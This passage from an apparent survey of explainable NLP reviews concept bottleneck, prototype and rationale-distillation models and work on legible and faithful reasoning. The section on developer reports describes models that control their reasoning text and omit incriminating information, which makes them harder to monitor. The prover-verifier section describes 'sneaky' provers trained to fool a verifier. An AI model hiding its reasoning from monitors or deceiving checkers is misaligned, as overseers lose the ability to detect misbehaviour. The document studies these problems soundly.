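C-NAT took 47 milliseconds per example, compared with 793 for a word-by-word Transformer and 1,006 for e-INFERSENT. The table shows C-NAT's accuracy on SNLI. Unlike the MPII paper, the C-NAT paper reports how each model performs without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 80.62 | 79.46 |
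| C-NAT, generating word by word | 82.41 | 80.47 |
| C-NAT | 82.41 | 85.23 |

Learning to explain raised C-NAT's accuracy by 2.82 points (the text of the paper gives 2.07). The gain must come from training the shared parts of the network on both tasks, because the label doesn't depend on the words chosen for the explanation. When C-NAT generated words one at a time, explaining lowered its accuracy by 1.94 points. Liu, Chen and Dai attribute the drop to exposure bias, which arises when a model learns from correct human text but must continue from its own imperfect text when used. MPII also writes word by word and still reached 87.32% accuracy, but the paper doesn't compare the two systems, so it is unclear whether MPII avoids this problem or started from a stronger set-up.

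C-NAT can also train with few or no human explanations. For the task of judging whether two people in a sentence are married, the researchers turned 30 human explanations into templates and filled them in automatically for about 22,000 examples. Accuracy rose from 85.01% to 87.14%.

One version of C-NAT was trained on SNLI without any human explanations. It learned to produce paraphrases of the input, made by automatic translation, as its explanations, with a language model improving the fluency. A paraphrase of two sentences doesn't explain why one contradicts the other. Yet the results scored 72.69, compared with 85.10 for the version trained on human explanations. The scores came from a classifier that, much like MPII's critic, rates whether an explanation is reasonable for its input and label, so classifiers of this kind can apparently give quite high scores to restatements.

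## Explaining at several levels: words, concepts and examples

In the systems below, the levels belong to the explanation itself, unlike MPII's levels: the words that mattered, the general idea they express, and similar known examples. "We waited forty minutes for the bill" and "nobody came to our table" have no important words in common, yet a reader would recognize both as complaints about slow service. A concept or a similar example can show this connection, which highlighted words can't.

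The extra levels also give a model more ways to compute its answer from one thing and display another.

### CLARITY: a span, its concepts and a label

A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a limited set of concepts, then computes the answer from those scores alone. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, put a word selector in front of such a model. Their system, CLARITY, works in four steps:

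1. An encoder such as BERT turns each token of the text into a vector.
2. A selector marks an unbroken span, by default about 20% of the text.
3. A concept mapper averages the vectors of the marked tokens and converts the average into scores between 0 and 1, one per concept. There are 50 concepts for film reviews (SST-2), 75 for Yelp reviews and 200 for DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories.
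4. A classifier picks the label from the concept scores.

The training loss is

L = λ₁L_cls + λ₂L_contiguity + λ₃L_diversity + λ₄L_sparsity

L_cls is the usual classification loss. L_contiguity counts the switches between marked and unmarked tokens, as Lei and colleagues did for their selector. L_diversity pushes the weight vectors of different concepts towards orthogonality by penalizing the distance between WWᵀ and the identity matrix, where W holds those vectors. L_sparsity keeps the span near its target length and the number of active concepts low. No term specifies what a concept should mean.

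The table gives accuracy in per cent. AG News contains news articles on four topics, and CEBaB contains restaurant reviews. Bailleux and colleagues report the scores for CB-LLM and C³M, two other concept bottleneck systems.

| | AG News | DBpedia | CEBaB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT-base | 91.0 | 99.4 | 78.9 | 96.2 | 90.7 |
| CLARITY, BERT-base | 90.8 | 99.4 | 79.1 | 96.2 | – |
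| CLARITY, DistilBERT | 90.6 | 99.3 | 78.4 | 96.0 | 90.1 |
| CB-LLM, BERT | 90.0 | 99.3 | 76.5 | 95.0 | 89.5 |
| C³M, BERT | 91.5 | 99.5 | 79.3 | 95.8 | 90.2 |

CLARITY scores within 0.2 points of the plain model when both use the same encoder. The DistilBERT version loses up to 0.6 points, but DistilBERT is a smaller encoder, and the comparison doesn't include a plain DistilBERT model. Differences of this size mean little, because the default DistilBERT version scores 0.1 to 0.4 points lower in another table in the same paper.

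Larger encoders made CLARITY more accurate but its spans less stable. Bailleux and colleagues counted how often the span for a given text changed substantially during training. On their scale, where 1 means no such changes, DistilBERT scored 0.82 and RoBERTa-large 0.58.

#### Two routes around the concepts

CLARITY has an optional skip connection that gives the classifier the encoder's summary of the whole text alongside the concept scores. The classifier can then predict the label from the summary and ignore the concepts, just as an IR→O model can ignore its rationale. Bailleux and colleagues don't state whether they used the connection for the reported results. If they did, those results don't measure how well the classifier can predict labels from the concepts alone.

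Even without the connection, text outside the span can influence the prediction by a second route. The encoder reads the full text before the selector marks anything, so the vector for each marked token already reflects the words around it. This is not true of the predictor's input in a select-then-predict system. When Bailleux and colleagues gave the DistilBERT version only the span, its prediction matched the one from the full text in 88% of cases on average, ranging from 83% on CEBaB to 94% on DBpedia. Masked text is unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the mismatches. But in their analysis of the failures, the most common cause (42%) was that the model had relied on context missing from the span.

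#### Concepts with numbers instead of names

To find out what a concept does, Bailleux and colleagues change its score and leave the others alone. Setting the score to 0 tests whether the prediction needs the concept, and setting it to 1 tests whether the concept is enough to produce the prediction. The effect is

Δp = f(c′) − f(c)

where c is the original list of concept scores, c′ the altered list and f the classifier's output probability.

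They show results for five reviews. In four, changing any of the top concepts left the probability of "positive" close to 1. In the fifth, it was close to 0 whichever concept they changed. They say this reversed the prediction, but the probabilities would look the same if the model had classified that review as negative from the start.

The ten most active concepts were also all active in the same 20 examples and no others. This would explain why changing one concept has so little effect. Suppose ten concepts always fire together and each adds 0.5 to the score for "positive". The total of 5 corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. Switching off one concept leaves 4.5, or 98.9%, while switching off all ten leaves 50%. The diversity loss doesn't prevent concepts from firing together, because one input can activate many of them even when their weight vectors are separated.

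The concepts have labels such as "Concept_12", so a person has to work out their meaning from the texts that activate them. On restaurant reviews, Concept_12 scored 0.87 to 0.88 for food, service, ambience and noise. It probably represents general approval, so naming it "good service" after looking at a few reviews would mislead readers.

Keeping only the three most active concepts lowered average accuracy from 90.6% to 89.4%. Bailleux and colleagues take this as a sign of efficiency, but the same result would be expected if every concept carried much the same information about the label. They acknowledge that the concepts may work more like a group vote than like separate features, which would make each one harder to interpret.

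CB-LLM deals with the naming problem more directly by training its concept neurons to match concept scores, so a name has some content that doesn't depend on the label. CB-LLM is about one point less accurate than plain BERT on average, and 2.4 points less accurate on CEBaB. C³M shows no such loss on average, so concept bottlenecks don't inevitably reduce accuracy.

### Justifying an answer by its likeness to examples

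A prototype model classifies a text by comparing it with learned reference points. The explanation takes the form "this review is positive because it resembles these positive reviews". Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, add this mechanism to models such as BERT and RoBERTa:

1. The encoder and an attention layer turn the text into one vector.
2. The model computes the vector's similarity to each of N prototypes, which are also vectors. Every class has an equal share of them.
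3. A final layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each class.
4. After training, each prototype gets a caption, which is the closest training text from the same class.

The loss combines classification with two terms that arrange the prototypes:

L = λ₀L_ce + λ₁L_coh + λ₂L_sep, with λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ = 1

For each training text, the loss term L_coh pulls the K most distant prototypes of the correct class closer, and the loss term L_sep pushes the K nearest prototypes of other classes away. On IMDb film reviews, accuracy was highest when the classification loss had a weight of only 0.3. A higher weight made the prototypes less representative and lowered accuracy.

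*ProtoLens* (Wei and Zhu, 2025) compares parts of a text with the prototypes, because a single review can praise the visuals and criticize the plot. For each prototype, it scores short pieces of the text (five words works best) by their similarity to the prototype, then fits a set of bell curves to where the high scores fall. It selects the span from μ − σ to μ + σ, where μ is the main curve's centre and σ is its width. ProtoLens encodes this span separately, so words outside it can't influence the span's vector as they can in CLARITY, though they can still influence which span ProtoLens selects.

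In one film review, "highly entertaining flick" had a similarity of 0.708 to a prototype with a weight of 0.985. A phrase about great actors had a similarity of 0.730 and a weight of 0.931, and one about a funny crime comedy had a similarity of 0.549 and a weight of 0.247. Multiplying each similarity by its weight gives contributions of about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.14 towards "positive", so a reader can see that the comedy phrase contributed little.

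The matches are less convincing in a negative review. ProtoLens linked "ended up watching it the whole 2 hours" to a prototype that Wei and Zhu interpret as frustration with the film. Someone who enjoyed the film could equally have written those words.

#### Accuracy against a plain model

The table compares each system with the same encoder without prototypes, in per cent. Proto-lm uses RoBERTa-large here, and ProtoLens uses MPNet.

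| System | Dataset | Plain encoder | With prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proto-lm | SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Proto-lm | SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 57.9 | 58.0 |
| Proto-lm | IMDb (film reviews) | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Proto-lm | MultiNLI | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| Proto-lm | RTE (entailment) | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| ProtoLens | IMDb | 84.6 | 90.3 |
| ProtoLens | Amazon (product reviews) | 89.9 | 93.7 |
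| ProtoLens | Yelp | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| ProtoLens | Hotel reviews | 96.1 | 96.3 |
| ProtoLens | Steam (game reviews) | 91.3 | 93.1 |

Proto-lm performs about as well as the plain models. With each of the five encoders tested, prototypes lowered accuracy on MultiNLI, by 0.1 to 0.9 points, and raised it on RTE, by 1.7 to 6.1 points. Xie and colleagues tuned Proto-lm for each task but took most of the plain models' scores from earlier publications, so some of the gains may come from the tuning.

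Much of ProtoLens's large gain on IMDb comes from a weak baseline, plain MPNet. In the same comparison, a simple classifier based on word counts scored 87.7%, about three points above plain MPNet. Xie and colleagues report 91.3% for plain BERT-base on IMDb, which is higher than the score for ProtoLens with MPNet. With a different encoder, bge-m3, ProtoLens reached 92.4%.

#### Whether the examples explain the answer

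The last layer of a prototype model is easy to check, because each prototype's contribution is a similarity multiplied by a weight. But the similarities depend on the encoder, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their system is only as interpretable as its encoder. A prototype's caption is only the nearest training text. It may differ from the prototype in ways that affect the model's output, and the explanation would not show this.

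Another problem is that there can be too many prototypes to read. Proto-lm's accuracy rose until it had about 1,000, so people in its user test saw only the five most similar ones. Many prototypes can also end up with the same caption. Xie and colleagues found the most variety when K was 1, but accuracy rose slightly with larger values. They call this a minor trade-off between interpretability and performance, although elsewhere they state that Proto-lm has no such trade-off.

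In the user test, crowdworkers tried to predict Proto-lm's answers. With its prototypes, they were right 90.0% of the time on SST-2 and 92.0% on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. With LIME's word scores, they were right 87.3% and 90.3% of the time.

These differences are small, and the prototypes may have helped by revealing the label. Every prototype belongs to a class, so the five nearest to a text that the model classifies as positive will mostly be positive reviews. A reader can copy their sentiment without learning anything about how the model decides, which is the kind of leakage that Hase and colleagues tried to correct for. The result for randomly chosen prototypes supports this suspicion, since accuracy on SST-2 was 42.3%. That is below chance, although readers should have been able to guess the model's answer most of the time from the review alone.

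### The 2020 claim that explaining improves accuracy

The idea that built-in explanations might raise accuracy is older than these systems. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Explaining Structures Improve NLP Models*, added a layer to a Transformer that gives a weight to every possible span of the input. A sentence of 20 words has 210 spans. The layer represents each one by combining the vectors of its first and last words, then computes

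h̃ = Σ α(i, j) · h(i, j)

where h(i, j) is the vector for the span from word i to word j, and α(i, j) is its weight. The weights add up to 1, and the model predicts the label from h̃. Training also rewards a high value of Σ α(i, j)², which concentrates the weight on a few spans. Two spans with weights of 0.5 give a sum of 0.5, while one span with all the weight gives 1.

The model reached 59.1% on SST-5 and 92.3% on SNLI, both records at the time. Sun and colleagues report that the model beat the same network without the layer, and present this as the first proof that a model can explain its own predictions without losing accuracy. The gain was probably modest, at least on SST-5, where Xie and colleagues report 57.9% for a plain RoBERTa-large.

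Better accuracy doesn't make the weights a good explanation, and the model has the same weakness as CLARITY. The span vectors come from the last layer of the Transformer, where every word's vector already contains information from the rest of the sentence. The paper criticizes gradient methods because nobody can isolate one span's information in the intermediate layers, but the same objection applies to its own span vectors. A weight of 0.9 on "a very good film" shows where in the network the model got its information, but that information may have come from words outside that span.

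### Explaining a finished model

Adding a layer changes the model, so its developers have to check whether its accuracy changed. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and observe how its output changes with its input. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) does this for summaries and answers to questions about a document. Its framework, MExGen, only queries the finished model, so it can't lower the model's accuracy.

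MExGen's levels are sizes of text, not degrees of abstraction. It begins with large units such as sentences, scores them all, then splits the most important ones into phrases or words and scores again. In the simplest version, the score of unit s is

ξₛ = S(x) − S(x without s)

where S measures how similar the model's output is to its original output. If removing a sentence reduces the similarity from 1.0 to 0.7, that sentence scores 0.3. Because S can compare the texts directly, MExGen also works with commercial models that return nothing but text. In one example, it traced the word "motorway" in a summary back to "M54" in the article.

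MExGen requires many extra calls to the model. Another version, C-LIME, changes a few units at a time and might use ten altered inputs per unit. For a document of 30 sentences with 20 words each, scoring all 600 words would take 6,000 calls. Scoring the 30 sentences first takes 300 calls. Splitting the top three sentences into words leaves 27 sentences and 60 words, which take another 870, for a total of 1,170. CLARITY, by comparison, produces both its answer and its explanation in one pass. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that MExGen identifies the influential parts of a text more reliably than comparable methods that used at least as many calls.

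Prototypes can also explain a model that has already been trained. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) trains a small prototype model, ProtoSurE, to imitate a language model's classifications, then uses ProtoSurE's reasons as the explanation. In one example, a hotel review is classified as positive because its sentences match prototypes for cleanliness, service and breakfast. As few as 128 examples gave nearly the best results.

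ProtoSurE agreed with the language models 89.6% of the time on average, so for about one text in ten it explains an answer that the language model didn't give. Even agreement doesn't guarantee a correct explanation unless models with the same predictions reason in the same way, which is the first assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. Wei and colleagues therefore also tested which sentences matter by removing the ones that ProtoSurE ranked highest. This reduced the language models' confidence more than removing the sentences chosen by four word-scoring methods.

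### TLRD: teaching a model to write three levels

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, put the levels into written rationales. TLRD stands for tri-level rationale distillation, and it trains language models to make predictions from rows of tabular data, such as loan applications. Each rationale has three parts, illustrated here by one applicant who defaulted:

- The instance level interprets the applicant's details using common sense. Someone without a car, for example, has one less asset to sell.
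- The dataset level compares the details with statistics. A certain document flag is set for 77.8% of defaulters and 70.4% of other applicants, so it slightly raises the risk.
- The comparison level looks at similar past cases. The applicant's external credit score of 0.225 is lower than those of many similar people who repaid.

A large teacher model writes the training rationales. It receives the row, the statistics, 16 similar cases and the correct answer, and explains why that answer is plausible. A smaller student model then learns to write the rationale and then the answer from the row alone.

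The table shows results for the student Gemma 3-12B with GPT-OSS-120B as its teacher. The Home Credit task is to predict whether an applicant will default, and the OkCupid task is to predict the type of job held by the person who wrote a dating profile. Both are scored by F1, averaged over the classes for OkCupid. The Diamonds task is to predict a price, and its score is the typical error in dollars (root mean squared error).

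| | Home Credit (higher is better) | OkCupid (higher is better) | Diamonds (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0 | 50.3 | 2,590 |
| Trained on free-form rationales | 20.0 | 44.8 | 1,152 |
| TLRD | 25.7 | 56.1 | 946 |
| Trained on labels only | 28.1 | 58.7 | 689 |
| Best non-language model | 29.8 | 58.9 | 496 |

For one student model, the three-level format did clearly better than free-form rationales, but training on labels alone did better than both. With Llama 3.1-8B, label-only training gave the best results on Home Credit and Diamonds, while with Qwen3-8B, TLRD gave the best results on all three datasets. Liang and colleagues state that TLRD gives the best classification results for each student, but their comparison leaves out the label-only models, which appear only in an appendix.

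#### What label-only training destroys

The label-only models had almost completely lost the ability to explain their answers. When Liang and colleagues asked for an explanation, the models often returned malformed text or just another label. Having to explain also lowered Gemma's OkCupid score from 58.7 to 49.0, slightly below the untrained model's. In one case it classified a person with an ordinary job as a student because the profile listed a "masters program" under education.

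Two other papers describe similar losses. In *CLSGen* (2026), a language model's text began to deteriorate as soon as classification training started, and after the eleventh epoch the model could barely write. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) shows that reasoning models can stop producing reasoning when developers fine-tune them on data that contains none, a problem that accuracy scores largely hide.

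A developer may not need rationales from a teacher to preserve a model's reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* found that leaving parts of the output out of the training loss preserved much of the reasoning, and that training on a teacher's reasoning wasn't always better. Changing the loss this way protects an ability the model already has, whereas TLRD also teaches facts about the dataset.

#### What the rationales are evidence of

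Only 15 of the roughly 69,000 numbers cited in TLRD's rationales were wrong across four datasets and three students, although the students had no access to the statistics when they wrote. Five annotators, who didn't use the rationales to make decisions, rated their usefulness for decisions at 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.6 to 3.7 for free-form rationales.

A second model, GPT-5.5, inferred the student's answer from the rationale in 97 to 100% of cases, even without the concluding statement. Like MPII's Critic-Score, this measures consistency rather than faithfulness.

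The comparison level needs the most caution because the student retrieves no past cases when it generates statements about how the applicant differs from "similar non-default records". The training data supported such statements for 93 to 99% of the sampled cases, so they are usually true, but they are based on a general pattern the student learned in training rather than an actual comparison. Similar cases can also be poor evidence. Liang and colleagues found Home Credit applicants with a similarity of 0.99 but different outcomes.

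They suggest using decision-tree models for fast predictions and TLRD to explain selected cases, including for audits of individual decisions. TLRD's explanation could give a loan officer useful evidence about an applicant, but it wouldn't explain the tree model's decision, because TLRD makes its own prediction from the row without examining the trees.

### Which level carries the decision

| System | What determines the answer | What describes it |
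|---|---|---|
| CLARITY | Concept scores, plus a summary of the whole text if the skip connection is on | The marked words and any names people give the concepts |
| Proto-lm, ProtoLens | Weighted similarities to prototype vectors | The training texts used as captions |
| Span-weight model | A weighted sum of span vectors | The words at each span's position |
| MExGen | The finished model | Measured effects of changing the text |
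| ProtoSurE | The finished model | An imitation's weighted similarities and their captions |
| TLRD | Possibly the rationale, which comes before the answer | Any part of the rationale that the answer doesn't depend on |

The methods in the first three rows compute their answers from vectors and scores, and the readable text is a translation of those. Replacing every caption in Proto-lm with a random sentence would not change any answers. Editing a concept score in CLARITY can change the answer, so the concepts are part of the decision, though they are hard to put into words.

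MExGen's scores play no part in the decision, but they can be better evidence of how the words affected the model's output than the span CLARITY marks. The scores measure how the output changed when the text changed, whereas the marked span's influence may come from words outside it.

TLRD is the only system here whose readable text could itself determine the answer. Researchers could test this by deleting one level at a time from a finished rationale and having the student answer from the rest, much as Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short. If removing the comparison with similar cases never changed the answer, that level would only describe the decision without affecting it.

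## Training reasoning models to be correct and easy to follow

Like TLRD's students, reasoning models write their reasons before their answers. Developers now train these models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the attempts that earn a high reward become more likely. Each attempt is a passage of text followed by an answer, and the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is correct.

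Reasoning models change the trade-off between explaining answers and getting them right. The T5 models of 2020 learned to imitate rationales that people had written, and they lost up to six points of accuracy. A reasoning model is rewarded for correct answers and learns to write whatever text leads to them, so the text usually raises accuracy. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a person can follow the text or whether it mentions what influenced the answer.

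### What happens when only the answer counts

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its solutions hard to follow. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school mathematics. It became very accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each question in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

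Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They did this reliably for solutions written before the training. They were slower and less accurate with solutions from the trained model, especially on questions the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most needed. Length alone may explain some of this, since even a clear solution is hard to read in 45 seconds if it is long.

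Later reasoning models don't seem to have become unreadable in general. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the reasoning of five models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on hard questions the models had answered correctly. Legibility was scored from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout), and the models averaged between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum. A second score, for whether the text contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, averaged 95.3% to 99.4%.

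These scores are a less demanding test than Kirchner and colleagues'. The rater had no time limit, and the rubric doesn't penalize long texts or wrong turns. A solution that works through a problem three times could get full marks from the rater and still be too long for a contractor to check in 45 seconds. Emmons and colleagues also state that their scores don't measure faithfulness.

A tougher test is whether a less capable reader can use the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 passages of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school admission questions. They gave two small models increasingly long portions of each passage and recorded how often the small models answered correctly. Their main score is average accuracy across all portions, so reasoning scores well if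 it helps early.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but its reasoning ranked eleventh in usefulness to the small models. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and the usefulness of its reasoning. This correlation is weak, and it is weaker still in their overall ranking of the 12 models, at about −0.17. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and had the most useful reasoning, while Magistral-Small was seventh in accuracy and had the least useful. So a highly accurate model can still produce reasoning that a weaker model can follow. The 12 models differ in much more than their rewards, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards.

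#### What developers report

Roytburg and colleagues left out commercial models such as GPT-5 because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, describes the model's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. The model's reward may not be the cause, since a more capable model might write more technically anyway.

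Two reports from September concern monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its reasoning text better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it, though OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a similar ability to control the reasoning text, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. These findings concern faithfulness more than legibility, because a text that leaves out incriminating information can still be easy to read.

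### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was to reward solutions that a much weaker model could check. The model that writes solutions is the prover, and the weaker model is the verifier. Training goes through several rounds:

1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover receives a problem and one of two roles. In the helpful role it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier, and in the sneaky role an incorrect one that does.
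3. The prover trains by reinforcement learning until its sneaky solutions are as convincing as its correct ones.
4. The next round starts with a fresh verifier, which also trains on the solutions from earlier rounds and so learns to catch their tricks.

The reward for the helpful role depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for other solutions to the same problem. If v is positive, a correct solution gets v and an incorrect one gets −v. If v is zero or negative, the solution gets −1 either way. A correct solution with a below-average score therefore gets −1, while an incorrect one with a v of 0.5 gets −0.5, so the reward prioritizes being convincing over being correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the opposite priority, giving every incorrect solution a low fixed reward, and training went worse.

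By the last round, contractors could judge the helpful solutions about as well as those written before training, and the model was considerably more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax.

The result depended on the verifier's size. Training worked when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the smallest verifier couldn't check the solutions at all, and that a prover can easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

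The goal was to let a reader check the solution, regardless of the process that produced it. In the terms used earlier, the method trains the model to provide evidence rather than explanation.

### REMUL: reasoning that other models can continue

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, from February 2026, presents REMUL (Reasoning Execution by Multiple Listeners), a method that also aims for faithfulness. It treats reasoning as faithful if another model of similar ability can continue it from partway through and reach the same answer. The model being trained is called the speaker, and the models that continue its reasoning are called the listeners.

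1. The speaker reads a question x, writes its reasoning and gives an answer a.
2. A program keeps the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the lines of reasoning, which makes three incomplete versions.
3. Three listeners (Ministral 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3, each with about 14 billion parameters) receive the question and each incomplete version. They continue the reasoning in their own way and answer, without seeing the speaker's answer.
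4. The speaker earns one point for each of the nine answers that matches its own.
5. The speaker makes five attempts at each question, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely.
6. Once this training is over, a separate stage teaches the speaker to give correct answers.

The reward in step 4 is

r_match = Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[aᵢⱼ = a]

where aᵢⱼ is the answer that listener i gives after reading version j, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The reward doesn't depend on whether a is correct.

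Step 6 uses ordinary supervised training with the loss

L_ans = −Σₖ log p(yₖ | x, y₍<ₖ₎)

where k runs only over the tokens of the final answer. The tokens before yₖ include the reasoning, so the model reads its reasoning while it learns to answer, but the loss gives it no direct push to reword that reasoning. This stage trains a small set of added weights, which the researchers then merge into the model.

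The training questions were 1,250 problems from five tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. The tests used four other sets, which covered mixed hard problems (BBEH), logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogicBench), murder mysteries (MuSR) and formal logic (FOLIO).

#### Results for Qwen3-14B

The table gives averages over the four test sets. The hint column is the percentage of cases in which the reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The AOC columns come from the tests that cut reasoning short or add mistakes to it (higher is better). GPT-OSS 20B rated legibility using the rubric of Emmons and colleagues.

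| Training | Accuracy | Hint mentioned | AOC, cut short | AOC, mistake added | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| Correctness reward only | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 | 91.1 |
| Listener reward only | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 | 94.7 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 | 93.2 |
| Reward for mentioning hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 | – |
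| Steering, no training | 51.9 | 67.2 | 0.457 | 0.713 | – |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 | 94.1 |

The second row supports the worry about correctness-only rewards more directly than a comparison between different models can, because the same model became more accurate and got worse on every other measure. Legibility fell only slightly, though, by 2.1 percentage points, which is less than a tenth of a level on the rubric's scale from 0 to 4.

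The listener reward had the opposite effect, raising hint mentions by 4.1 points and lowering accuracy by 3.2 points. One likely reason is that the speaker loses reward when it finds a correct answer that the listeners miss, and gains reward when it makes a mistake that they share.

REMUL raised accuracy by 1.8 points and hint mentions by 2.5 points over the untrained model. With Phi-4 as the speaker, the gains were 1.5 and 2.5 points.

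#### Why adding the rewards together failed

The obvious way to get both benefits is to add a bonus for correct answers:

r_bal = r_match + λ · 1[a = g]

where g is the correct answer and λ is the number of listeners, here 3. This lowered accuracy by 1.5 points and hint mentions by 2.2. During training, the listener part of the reward rose more slowly than it did alone, and the correctness part hardly rose at all.

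One cause may be how the reward is weighted. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reproduce earns 9 points, while a correct answer that only five reproduce earns 5 + 3 = 8, so training favours the wrong one. Correctness contributes at most 3 of the 12 available points, although the paper describes the two goals as equally rewarded. A larger λ might have worked better, but the paper reports results only for this value. Kirchner and colleagues had trouble when they put correctness first, so finding a good weight may not be easy.

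REMUL avoids the conflict by training for the two goals at different times and on different parts of the text. The second stage raised accuracy from 48.1% to 53.0%, but lowered hint mentions by 1.5 points and the first AOC score by 0.021. Small losses like these are unsurprising, because if the reasoning supports option B and the correct answer is A, L_ans still trains the model to write A, which weakens the link between reasoning and answer. No model in the comparison went through the second stage alone, so it is unclear how much accuracy that stage would have added without the listeners.

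REMUL reduces the trade-off but doesn't eliminate it. Correctness-only training was more accurate than REMUL by about one percentage point with Qwen3 and about one and a half with Phi-4. The gap was widest for Qwen3 on the logic-grid puzzles, where correctness-only training scored 38.3% and REMUL 35.7%, a difference of about 85 of the 3,259 questions.

#### How strong the evidence is

Three of the four test sets are small. BBEH has 120 questions here, so REMUL's two-point gain in accuracy amounts to two or three questions. The hint test uses even fewer, because it counts only the questions on which the hint changed the answer. On BBEH, the untrained model mentioned the hint in 34 of 60 such cases and REMUL in 35 of 59, which the paper reports as a rise from 56.7% to 59.3%.

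The logic-grid puzzles are a better guide. REMUL's accuracy on them rose by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance with more than 3,000 questions. Hint mentions rose from 67.3% to 70.1% of roughly 1,250 cases. That increase alone could easily be chance, but it is more believable because hint mentions rose on all four test sets with both speakers.

The hint test is also rather crude. A program searches the reasoning for phrases such as "You said", "I agree" and "Hint", so a model that writes "I will ignore the hint" is counted as attributing its answer to the hint. The published prompt puts the correct answer in the hint, so the test doesn't show whether a model's reasoning would disclose that a hint had misled it. REMUL also made Qwen3 somewhat more likely to change its answer to match a hint (41.8% of cases, up from 38.6%). A model that defers more to users may write "I agree" more often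 without describing its decisions any better.

REMUL's AOC results are harder to dismiss. This version of AOC counts correct answers, so a model that gets fewer questions right tends to have a higher AOC even if it doesn't rely more on its reasoning. That could account for part of the gain from the listener reward alone. But REMUL became more accurate, which should have lowered its AOC, and its AOC still rose on average. The murder mysteries were an exception on the first test, where AOC fell from 0.332 to 0.325.

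MAT-Steer, a steering method, adds fixed values to the model's internal activity while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. It achieved about half of REMUL's gain in hint mentions and most of its gain on the first AOC test, with slightly better accuracy than the untrained model.

#### What agreement among listeners shows

The listeners see the question as well as the reasoning, as in the IR→O arrangement. On an easy question, they could ignore the reasoning, answer on their own and still match the speaker. The speaker could also earn all nine points by stating its answer in the first quarter of the text. It doesn't seem to have done this, because it would then have given the same answer when its reasoning was cut short, which would have lowered its AOC.

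Even when the listeners rely on the reasoning, their agreement shows only that the text leads to the answer. If the invented "driving" model learned to write that walking through a store is incompatible with sitting in a car, all three listeners would answer "contradiction" and the model would get the full reward. Agreement is a good test of whether a text supports its conclusion, which is closer to Kirchner and colleagues' legibility than to faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

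Using several different listeners mattered. With three copies of the speaker as listeners, accuracy on BBEH and the logic-grid puzzles was about the same as with REMUL, but most of the gain in hint mentions disappeared. With one randomly chosen listener, accuracy fell below the untrained model's on both. Different models are less likely to share the speaker's habits, so the speaker has to write out steps that a copy of itself would fill in.

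REMUL's reasoning was about 5% shorter on three of the four sets and 2.6% longer on the murder mysteries. It also contained fewer phrases like "Wait" and "Hold on", which signal that a model is abandoning a line of thought. The researchers count both changes as improvements, and a person might well prefer the result, but shorter reasoning isn't always easier to use. In Roytburg and colleagues' comparison, the Gemma 3 models wrote some of the shortest reasoning with the least backtracking but ranked only seventh and eighth in usefulness to small models. REMUL's listeners are about as capable as its speaker, so they may be able to follow reasoning with gaps that a weaker reader couldn't fill.

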